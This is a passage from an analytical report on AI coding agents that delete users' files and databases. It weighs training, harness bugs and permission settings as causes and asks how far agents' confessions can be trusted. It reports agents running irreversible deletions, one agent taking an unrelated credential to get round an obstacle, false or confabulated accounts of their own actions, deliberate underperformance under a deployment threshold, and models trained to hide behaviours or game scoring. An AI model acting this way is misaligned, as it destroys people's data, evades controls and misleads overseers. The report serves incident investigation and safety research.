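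The researchers looked for breakdowns that a developer had visibly objected to or corrected. A language model, GPT-5.4, extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected those the evidence did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Most episodes were minor, and about nine in ten caused the developer only extra work or a loss of trust.

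In more than a third of the rejected candidates, the extraction model had flagged the agent for not doing something it was asked to do, but the exported chat did not show everything the agent did. Many tools display commands and file changes separately from the conversation, so a chat published in a report of a deletion, like Baude's, can also leave them out.

GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode a cause, using categories that two researchers had developed by reading samples. It chose "cannot determine" for 26.85% of the episodes, more than 4,300. The true proportion of doubtful cases is likely higher, because people disagreed about the rest as well. When the two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they chose exactly the same causes only 65% of the time. The model matched their final, agreed labels 72% of the time. Even with the conversation in front of them, the researchers agreed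 less often on why an agent had done something than on what had gone wrong, where they agreed 79% of the time.

The largest category, at 36.49%, was failure to follow an instruction. Under the researchers' coding guide, this label applies only when the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and "no specific upstream mechanism" explains why, so it covers the cases left over after annotators have considered ambiguity, lost context and similar causes. According to Tang and colleagues, direct evidence in the log supported 94% of these labels. That evidence shows that the agent failed to comply. But the label, like Anthropic's term "overeager", names a behaviour without identifying where it came from, so the size of the category doesn't show that the models were badly trained.

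In one of the study's examples, a developer wanted to add passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the project's Terraform files in ways that would replace the existing pool of user accounts. The developer wrote angrily that this had destroyed user data, and later that another change would have deleted the pool again. The study labels the cause as a failure to follow an instruction, but describes the agent as having failed to infer the constraint once the loss was visible, which is different from ignoring something the developer had stated. The agent might equally have acted without reading Terraform's plan, or not have known that the change would force a replacement.

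Two smaller categories come closer to the training hypothesis. Premature action, in which an agent acts before gathering enough information about the project, accounted for 11.11% of episodes. Annotators put another 2.44% in a category for agents that follow a "trained default behavior" or general good practice against the developer's stated wishes. This is the only category that mentions training, and annotators assigned it from the pattern of the conversation, without information about how the model was trained. The guide prohibits them from speculating about training in undetermined cases.

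Tang and colleagues found that, over the period they studied, violations of developers' constraints grew as a share of all episodes, while faulty code declined. They conjecture that current training rewards may favour correct code and finished tasks because obedience to a particular developer's rules is harder to measure. This is plausible and close to the training hypothesis. But they can't test it with their data, because the SpecStory exports don't identify the model, and Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in the other set.

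## Unknown model versions, harness changes and permission settings

Most of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied cannot be tied to a particular model. The SpecStory exports, which supplied 14,789 of the 20,574 sessions, do not record the model, and 9,114 sessions do not identify the agent either. This matters for the training hypothesis because training shapes a particular set of weights, while the complaint "Claude Code deleted my files" identifies only a product. A product's weights, harness and settings can all change under the same name, sometimes without the user knowing.

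### What a product name covers

One product can run several models. OpenAI offers Codex subscribers GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, plus the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for routine messages, according to one edition of the Codex manual. A complaint that "Codex" deleted a folder could involve any of the four, and a tendency in one model may not exist in the others.

Readers can also confuse which company made the harness and which made the model. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), an article about the PocketOS deletion on the news site Tech.co, describes Cursor in its subheading as "operated by Anthropic", although the body correctly says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 powered the agent. A different company makes Cursor and writes its system prompt. Someone who read only the subheading would attribute the harness and the weights to the same company, and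 might take a fault in Cursor's software as evidence about Anthropic's training. Tech.co also used the subheading as the page's description, which search engines and link previews often display.

Settings vary even between people who use the same product and model. OpenAI tells Codex users to configure the sandbox, approvals and network access to suit their tolerance for risk. In the Auto preset, Codex edits files and runs commands freely within the working directory but asks before it edits anything outside. In read-only mode, it changes nothing. When Codex uses a connected app, it always asks before taking an action that the app's developer has labelled destructive. If the developer hasn't labelled a destructive action, the user may get no warning.

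### When the provider found another cause

Users tend to blame the model when an agent gets worse. Anthropic has twice traced such complaints to something other than the weights.

In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported degraded or inconsistent responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the three faults Anthropic found in the systems that serve its models. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A server misconfiguration corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A fault in a compiler, which translates a model's calculations into chip instructions, disrupted a step in choosing the next piece of text and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

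Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Two people could therefore accurately report using the same model on the same day but have had different experiences of it. The bugs were also slow to find. According to a status notice reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. Three days after that notice, an update to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models.

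None of these faults changed the weights, so the model version would have been the same before, during and after them. To tell whether one of them affected a session, an investigator would need the date and, ideally, a record of which servers handled the session, in addition to the exact model version. No report of a deletion discussed so far includes that version.

The second investigation concerned the harness. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company attributes a month of complaints to three changes it had made to its agent software:

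- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, until a fix on 10 April.
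- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Wider testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The bug in the second change could plausibly make an agent dangerous. Anthropic writes that Claude kept working while it lost more and more of the reasoning behind what it was doing, and that users saw forgetfulness and odd tool choices. If an agent worked out that a folder held the only copy of some results, then lost that reasoning before cleaning up, it might delete the folder, and this would look like carelessness to an observer. However, Anthropic doesn't mention any lost data, and these changes can't explain the two best-known deletions of that spring. Grigorev lost his database on 26 February, before the first change, and PocketOS was using Cursor, which Anthropic doesn't list among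 the affected products.

Anthropic says it tunes the harness for each model before release, so a problem that starts with a new model may come from the software that arrived with it. On 16 April, for example, Anthropic shipped the new prompt alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A user whose agent got worse that day had good reason to suspect the new weights, but the drop in the later test also appeared with the older Opus 4.6, so the prompt was at least partly responsible.

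Testing the model separately would not have revealed the fault either, because programs that called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the reasoning bug in most command-line sessions. A saved log would have helped, because its entries include the software version, and an investigator could use that to check whether a session came before version 2.1.101, which fixed the bug.

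Willison (2026), in a weblog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models "were not to blame". That seems right for the three problems Anthropic described, since the same models were unaffected through the API. But Anthropic's list may be incomplete. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions and dated the decline to February, whereas the first change Anthropic listed came in March. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so if Laurenzo's date is right, possible causes of the earlier decline include the new weights and an unlisted change to the harness.

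*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, October 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that had grown around the launch of GPT-5-Codex. The team found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated compaction reduced performance within a session. To simplify the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. A version number alone may not show which combination of flags was in use.

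One of the team's findings does implicate the model. Codex normally edits a file by applying a patch, a description of which lines to change. When the model writes an invalid patch, the harness prompts it to try again. In some reported sessions, the model instead deleted the file and recreated it. This works if both steps succeed, but if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion or the second step fails, the file is gone. The team planned to limit risky sequences of edits in the short term and to "improve future models so they don't exhibit this behavior".

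OpenAI was therefore treating a destructive pattern as something to correct in the model. That fits the training hypothesis better than anything in Anthropic's two investigations. But Tibo doesn't say how often the model did this or where it learned to do it. People also commonly delete and rewrite a file when they have trouble editing it, so the model could have learned this from ordinary text before any reinforcement learning.

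### Thirty failures of control

Permission settings can be hard to establish even though users choose them, because users can be wrong about what the settings do. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines 30 episodes in which an agent, or the controls around it, did something the user had not expected.

The episodes came from public bug reports, called issues, that users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI filed on GitHub. Yan's main search returned 1,161 issues, which a script ranked by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation of control and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan had already read 16 issues closely from an earlier search, and then read the 90 highest-ranked of those remaining. Yan included 28 of these 106 issues, which yielded 30 episodes because one thread contained three people's accounts.

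This procedure favours well-documented failures, so the counts cannot show how often controls fail or which product is safest. Yan did all the labelling alone, with suggestions from an AI assistant, and skipped a planned check of whether repeating it would produce the same labels. The sorting is still useful because Yan separated what each user believed about a control from the evidence of what the software enforced.

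Yan distinguishes four kinds of gap between the two. A *broken hard control* is a control that the user understood correctly but that failed. *Unclear enforcement* means that the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. A *soft instruction treated as hard* is a written request that the user relied on as if the software enforced it. An *unseen capability* is something the user did not know the agent or tool could do.

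The table combines these categories with the best available evidence for the mechanism in each episode, counted from Yan's index of cases.

| Kind of gap | Episodes | Reporter's account only | Reproduced | Confirmed in code | Confirmed by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement | 17 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Unseen capability | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft instruction treated as hard | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
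| Broken hard control | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

The five soft-instruction episodes bear most directly on the training hypothesis, because the outcome depended on how the model handled a written request. In all five, the only evidence for the mechanism is the reporter's own account, perhaps partly because such cases are hard to check. If a permission rule fails, another user can often reproduce the failure or read the code. But a model may act differently on the next attempt, so one attempt that ends well is only weak evidence against the original report.

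The 17 cases of unclear enforcement are a reason to read other reports cautiously. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in project subfolders, which is a documented feature. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular reading tool, but the harness had instructed the agent to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without receiving the rules. A shell command corrupted a file, and the damage spread to the backups before the user noticed. Without evidence of how the rules loaded, the user could reasonably, but wrongly, have reported that Claude ignored them.

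The settings shown on screen do not always match the rules in force. A "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off one user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's own diagnostic showed no problem. Conversely, in the desktop version of Codex, a hidden policy blocked deletions that users had explicitly authorized, even with full access on and approvals off. Users may therefore be mistaken when they report in good faith that "approvals were on" or "full access was off."

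One of the broken hard controls is relevant to the home-directory deletions that Sottiaux described. A Codex user had set a filter to hide certain environment variables (named values such as HOME) from the agent's shell, but a feature that saved and restored the shell's state brought them back. In a controlled comparison, an excluded test variable returned only when the feature was on. The bug affected hidden variables, not redefined ones, so it doesn't explain the deletions. But it shows that Codex's harness could undo a change to the environment without the user asking, which makes a harness fault more plausible in those cases.

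### Deny rules that did not deny, and a move that became a deletion

Two of Yan's episodes distinguish especially well between the harness's controls and the agent's choices. In the first, a Gemini CLI user wanted to make sure that the agent could never delete a branch of the code. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* explains how to do this with a rule that names the shell tool, gives the opening words of the forbidden command and sets the decision to "deny". The harness should then automatically block any matching command the agent issues.

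The user wrote rules against branch deletion and other dangerous commands. When the user checked the tool's policy listing, it showed all 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. A project contributor reproduced the failure, and Yan concluded that the software loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands. Such rules compare a command with a pattern, so a rule can appear in the list and still never match anything. Yan did not find the defect in the source code, and therefore graded the case as reproduced, not as confirmed in code. The user recovered the branch from a remote copy.

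This is good evidence of a harness fault. Someone who read only the user's first message might have concluded that the model overrode a prohibition, but a deny rule does not depend on the model's cooperation. The broken rule doesn't explain why the agent tried to delete the branch. Deleting it may have been a sensible step, such as tidying up after a merge, or the agent may have misunderstood the task.

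In the other episode, a Claude Code agent tried to move some folders with `mv`, the standard Unix command. The move failed because the destination was not empty. The agent then deleted the source folders with `rm -rf`, which does not ask for confirmation, and the user lost five project directories that had no backup. The user had relied on product safety guidance and expected a move never to turn into a deletion. Earlier in the session, the agent had used a reversible move to the trash.

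This case involves no failed permission rule, so it is better evidence of the agent's inclination than the deleted branch is. The trash command shows that the agent had a safer option. The training hypothesis offers a natural explanation, which is that the agent's goal was to get the folders out of their old location, deletion achieved that, and practice in disposable containers had given it no reason to hesitate. But the agent may also have made a mistake. A move normally leaves nothing at the source, so an agent that saw files at the destination might have believed that the copying was done and only the removal remained. The agent's output just before the deletion could show which explanation is right, but the only evidence for the mechanism is the reporter's account.

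The agent's response resembles the Codex team's account of a failed patch that led to a deleted file, and what Grigorev quoted when his agent turned to Terraform's destroy command. In all three cases, a careful method failed and the agent tried a blunter one. This pattern is more specific than "carelessness" and would be easier to test for, but a reader can also find such a pattern by picking similar stories from many reports.

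### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

The best-known dispute about permissions concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval. The newspaper also reported an incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

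Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. The company blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

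The two accounts may not conflict on the main point. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon described why the agent was able to do it. Amazon did not mention the deletion in its reply, so it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It also did not give the engineer's instruction, the model Kiro was running or the state of the environment. If the environment was already broken, rebuilding it might have been a reasonable choice that went badly.

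Amazon also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this doesn't show which setting was in use when the deletion happened. CRN inferred from the default, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that the AI had not bypassed human engineers. If the engineer did approve the deletion, the case would resemble Grigorev's, in which a person accepted an agent's bad proposal.

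Amazon blamed user error, then added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder saw a tension between the two, but the safeguards are consistent with either user error or agent error, because a second reviewer can catch both. Amazon's statements about the other incident are more open to question. It first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong outside AWS's services for customers, but outsiders can't tell from them whether anything did.

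Later summaries have favored one account or another without new evidence. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says in AI-generated text that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and that its actions "were central to the events". But the Financial Times reported that the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, so a researcher who counted unauthorized actions from such entries would include this one on doubtful grounds.

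A similar argument in March suggests what Amazon means by "cause". After several outages at its online shop, Fortune reported that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In ordinary usage, the tool's bad advice would be part of the cause. Amazon seems to reserve the word for the failure it thinks its staff or systems should have prevented. That is a defensible way to run an engineering review, but it leaves out the tool's contribution.

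### Whether bad permissions clear the model

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) makes a strong case for looking at permissions first. In every GPT-5.6 deletion that Vaughan found reports of, the user had enabled full access, without Codex's sandbox or approval prompts.

Permissions are often the right thing for an organization to fix first. People also mistype commands and misread variables, so a system that loses its data after one wrong command will probably lose it eventually, whether a person or an agent runs the command. Amazon reasons the same way when it argues that any tool could have caused the Kiro outage. Users who turn off the sandbox accept some of that risk. Restricting access also works even when nobody knows why the model erred.

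Permission settings may also influence what the model does. Some harnesses put the session's settings in the prompt, and a model told that it has full access may take riskier actions than one told that a person will review each command. The setting would then help explain the model's choice as well as the damage. Neither Vaughan nor Sottiaux offers evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6.

But the pattern Vaughan describes would appear with any model. A working sandbox that confines the agent to its workspace stops it from deleting a home directory elsewhere on the disk, so reports of such deletions will come mostly from people without a sandbox, whether the model is reckless or makes one mistake in a million commands. People seldom post about blocked attempts. The pattern is good evidence that sandboxes prevent losses, but it doesn't show whether the model is careless.

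Full access also does not explain why GPT-5.6 deleted the directory, since the same settings allowed it to print the value of HOME instead. The missing sandbox was only one of the three conditions in the statement by Sottiaux that Willison reproduced, and the other two concerned the model's own actions. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, OpenAI planned to update its system instructions as well as guide users towards safer permission settings. New instructions would make little sense as a remedy if OpenAI thought that the model's behaviour had played no part.

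One of Vaughan's examples fits the usual explanation poorly. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. Whatever access let the tests reach production, the reported error was not a confusion about HOME. If Lemos's account is accurate, the model had identified the tests as destructive and ran them anyway, perhaps mistaking the production database for a test one. To check this, an investigator would need to know what information about the database was in the agent's context before it ran the tests.

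A data loss can depend on both a permission fault and a trained habit, so finding the fault doesn't show whether training contributed. Permission records are better evidence of an agent's inclinations when a working control blocks it. If the harness refuses a deletion and the agent stops to ask, that is some evidence of caution. If the agent instead looks for another command that does the same thing, that is evidence of a willingness to work around controls, which a session with full access could not have shown.

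## Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

After an agent deletes something, the user usually asks why, and the agent's reply, or self-explanation, can become the best-known part of the story. A self-explanation proves little until someone has checked it against other evidence, because language models also write detailed, remorseful accounts of things that never happened. Even so, Crane presented the one from PocketOS as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

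### What the agents wrote

Replit's agent made claims about both its state of mind and the lost data. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Asked to rate the severity of the catastrophe, it answered 95 out of 100. It also said a rollback was impossible, and SaaStr quotes it as saying it had "destroyed all database versions".

The claim about the data was false. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also reversed database changes, and Lemkin got his data back. According to SaaStr, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin came to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. He also accused the agent of a cover-up, but Replit blamed "hallucination", according to SFist. A model can make this mistake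 without intending to deceive. Many systems can't restore a deleted database without a separate backup, so a model that lacked information about Replit's rollback could have given the answer that is usually right elsewhere.

Claude made a similar mistake about Baude's lecture notes. In the message Baude found after lunch, translated into Polish in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Claude said the files could not be restored, but Dropbox still had them. In the translated passage, Claude calls the deletion accidental and doesn't mention carelessness. The line about its "own carelessness" follows "You're right to be angry" in the Tom's Hardware headline, so Claude was probably replying to a complaint. If so, its account became more self-critical after Baude objected.

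In the PocketOS case, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the storage volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It then quoted a rule from its instructions and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane concluded that the agent had explained exactly which safety rules it ignored.

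The agent confessed to breaking a rule whose wording did not cover what it had done. The quoted rule prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a force push, which can overwrite the shared history of a code project. The agent deleted a volume through Railway's interface, which is not a git command, though whoever wrote the rule would surely have objected to the deletion as well.

The confession also omits what may be the most revealing step. According to Crane, the agent searched for a credential that would let it delete the volume and took one from a file unrelated to its task. This suggests the agent was willing to work around an obstacle, which is a different fault from guessing. The Verge's short note *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reported that the data was eventually recovered and advised readers to treat the details with caution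 because some came from the chatbot.

### How a model writes a confession

When a user asks an agent to explain a destructive command, the model has already finished the computation that produced it. The model generates the explanation in a new computation, based on the system prompt, what remains of the conversation and the user's latest message. It produces the reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text so far.

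When the model wrote its confession in the PocketOS case, its context probably included the deletion command, the rules and Crane's question, which would be enough to write most of the confession. If the transcript shows no request for Railway's documentation, the model can write that it didn't read the documentation. It can also pick out the rule that looks most relevant and say it broke that one. It can do all this without information about what led to the command. The harness may even have cleared the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

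The wording of a question can also shape the agent's explanation. "Why did you ignore my instructions and destroy my database?" assumes that the agent knew of the instructions and had a reason for ignoring them. An agreeable reply accepts both assumptions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that training can make models too agreeable when it gives too much weight to what users seem to prefer. It adds that some training data rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Both pressures favour a full confession over "I can't tell why I did that". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes an everyday version of this, in which a chatbot tells the user "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then often makes another error.

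People who have wrecked a colleague's work may well write that they panicked or were careless, and a model learns the vocabulary for its own explanations from many such messages. Once it has written a first sentence admitting a serious fault, a list of failings is a natural continuation.

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, got ChatGPT to apologize for things it had not done. In a new conversation with no history, Shane told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and asked for an explanation and a formal apology. ChatGPT replied that it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits" and neglected the candidate's lack of business acumen. It also apologized for advising Shane to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park.

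Because ChatGPT might have been playing along with an obvious joke, Shane also tried a mundane complaint, that it had advised planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had never given that advice, but it explained the supposed mistake by saying it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. It also promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future, although nothing in that conversation would affect how it answered anyone else.

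Shane concludes that apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are "meaningless". That goes a little too far for agents, because ChatGPT had no record of the events it apologized for, whereas an agent usually has a transcript of what happened and can describe it correctly. But the radish example does show that a model can give a specific, plausible reason for a decision it never made. An agent's explanation that "I guessed instead of verifying" may therefore be plausible, but its plausibility isn't evidence that guessing was the cause.

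In August 2025, the technology journalist Benj Edwards argued in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (reposted by Creative Collaboration) against questioning chatbots about their errors. One of his reasons is that a model generates text with some randomness, so it may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time, even when the prompt is identical. The user usually sees only one of the possible replies. If Lemkin had asked several copies of Replit's agent about the rollback, some might have told him to try it.

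### What the statements rest on

An agent's confession can mix accurate statements about the transcript with guesses about the model. The table groups some of the claims discussed above by what the agent could have based them on.

| Claim | Possible basis | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: the user never asked for a deletion | The user's messages | Read the session log |
| PocketOS: the agent had not read Railway's documentation | The commands and tool results | Search the session log |
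| PocketOS: the agent guessed that only staging was at risk | Perhaps a reasoning trace written before the command | Read the trace, if it survives |
| Replit: a rollback was impossible | General knowledge about databases | Try the rollback |
| Replit: the agent "panicked" | The order of events and the user's reaction | None that is direct |
| Baude: the agent was careless | The outcome and the user's complaint | See how often the model repeats the mistake |

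An agent's summary of its log can help an investigator find the relevant commands quickly. But it can't replace the log, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Zhao and colleagues found this in failed benchmark runs.

If an agent wrote a reasoning trace before running the command, neither the outcome nor an accusation can have shaped it. If the PocketOS agent had written "this volume belongs to staging" before deleting the volume, its later claim that it had guessed would have real support. If it had instead noted that production used the same volume, its confession would be wrong on its main point. Crane published neither the trace nor the exact wording of his question.

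Claims about motives have much less evidence behind them. According to SaaStr's account, Replit's agent panicked after its database queries came back empty. A log could confirm that the queries returned nothing and that destructive commands followed, which would suggest that the agent was reacting to a confusing result. The word "panicked" adds only an interpretation borrowed from human behaviour.

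An agent's claims about its training are even weaker evidence. Training changes a model's weights, but it does not leave the model with a record of the tasks it attempted or the rewards it received. An agent that says it became careless by training in disposable sandboxes can't be remembering them. It may have learned the idea from public text, where the training hypothesis is popular, or taken it from the user's question.

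### What reasoning traces leave out

Even a trace written before the act can omit what influenced it. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, uses a hint that begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and names a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the trace reflects it.

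A model's reasoning trace often doesn't mention a hint the model was given. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can shift a model's answers even when the trace never refers to it, citing earlier work that includes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Traces still tend to disclose more than text written for the user, such as an agent's confession. In a keyword analysis reported in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged the hints, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

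These figures come from counting words, and a trace can mention a hint that had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes this point and also argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, because it might accurately describe the steps the model took after the hint influenced it. That study used small models, with up to 8 billion weights.

Results also vary between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning stage. But that study used a single set of questions and only one type of hint, designed to exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. All of these experiments used short quiz questions, which are very different from an hour of work on someone's server.

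*Thought Branches* suggests that a hint might act as a subtle bias that accumulates over many sentences. A trained habit of haste could work the same way, with each sentence in the trace looking reasonable while the agent moves on a little too soon. A trace is therefore good evidence of what information the agent considered before it acted, but the absence of any sign of carelessness does little to rule out the habit.

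### Experiments on introspection

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reporting on its own earlier output can draw on both its transcript and the internal computations behind that output, including any that it did not put into words. It may not report those computations accurately.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can detect changes to its own activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey, at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activations associated with a word such as "dust", added it to the activations in a different conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection,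 the publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

So some of the reports did depend on the model's internal state. But even Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best models tested, failed most of the time on a task designed to reveal the ability. Lindsey also asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept raised Opus 4.1's rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Most of the affirmative answers therefore gave no indication of what had been injected.

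Another of Lindsey's experiments is much like questioning an agent after an incident. Lindsey forced the model to reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the word was intentional or an accident. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer apparently depended on its earlier state. The explanation was still false, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

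A model's denial can be wrong as well. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion weights could detect concepts that researchers had injected. The model usually denied that there had been an injection, although its internal activations carried clear signs of one. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. Whether the model reported an injection therefore depended partly on the prompt.

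The strongest argument for trusting self-reports is that models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training, even without remembering how they acquired them. The training hypothesis is about such habits. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. But those researchers had trained the habit into the models, so they knew the right answer. When an agent calls itself careless after deleting a folder, it could have inferred that from the transcript and the user's anger, whether or not it has the habit.

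### Models trained to report on themselves

Developers can train models to give better self-reports. For its confessions research, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide violations in that answer.

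OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

Almost all the misses occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realize it had made a mistake. This is a serious limitation for destructive actions, since many of them seem to start with this kind of confusion. Wisp's agent reported that production was healthy just after wiping it, and a confession requested then would probably have repeated the error.

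Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it much more likely to say clearly that it had failed an objective. The exception was a test in which developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess on that test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers also found that reasoning traces were often more useful than confessions for detecting the influence of a hint or bias.

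In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about a model's internal workings, with the correct answers taken from other measurements. In one task, a model described what kind of text activates a particular internal feature. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40 out of 100 before training for the task, even when only the best of five attempts counted, and 76 after. Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70 when trained to explain Llama's features. This suggests a model has some advantage in explaining itself, though most of the ability came from training.

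Introspection adapters come closer to what someone investigating a deletion would want. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made the copies describe those behaviours when asked. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent was allowed ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

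The adapter was less successful with a model that had learned 52 related behaviours for exploiting the scoring system used in training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of them, compared with two when the researchers questioned it without the adapter. But it never stated the objective that connected them, which was to maximize its score. If a model had learned a deletion habit, it might similarly report that it tends to skip checks but not why.

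The adapter also produces false alarms. It suggested deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that were underperforming on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not. It needs access to the model's weights, so a user of Claude Code or Codex couldn't apply it. There is no sign that the confessions from Replit, PocketOS or Baude's agent involved any of these methods.

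### Checking an explanation

An investigator who has the saved session and can still run the same model version can check an agent's explanation most simply by asking for it again. The investigator restores the conversation to the point just before the user demanded an explanation and puts the same question to many separate copies of the model. If the answers differ, with panic as the reason in some and a misread instruction in others, the original answer was only one of several the model could have given. Agreement is less informative than it seems, because every copy has the same weights and the same transcript.

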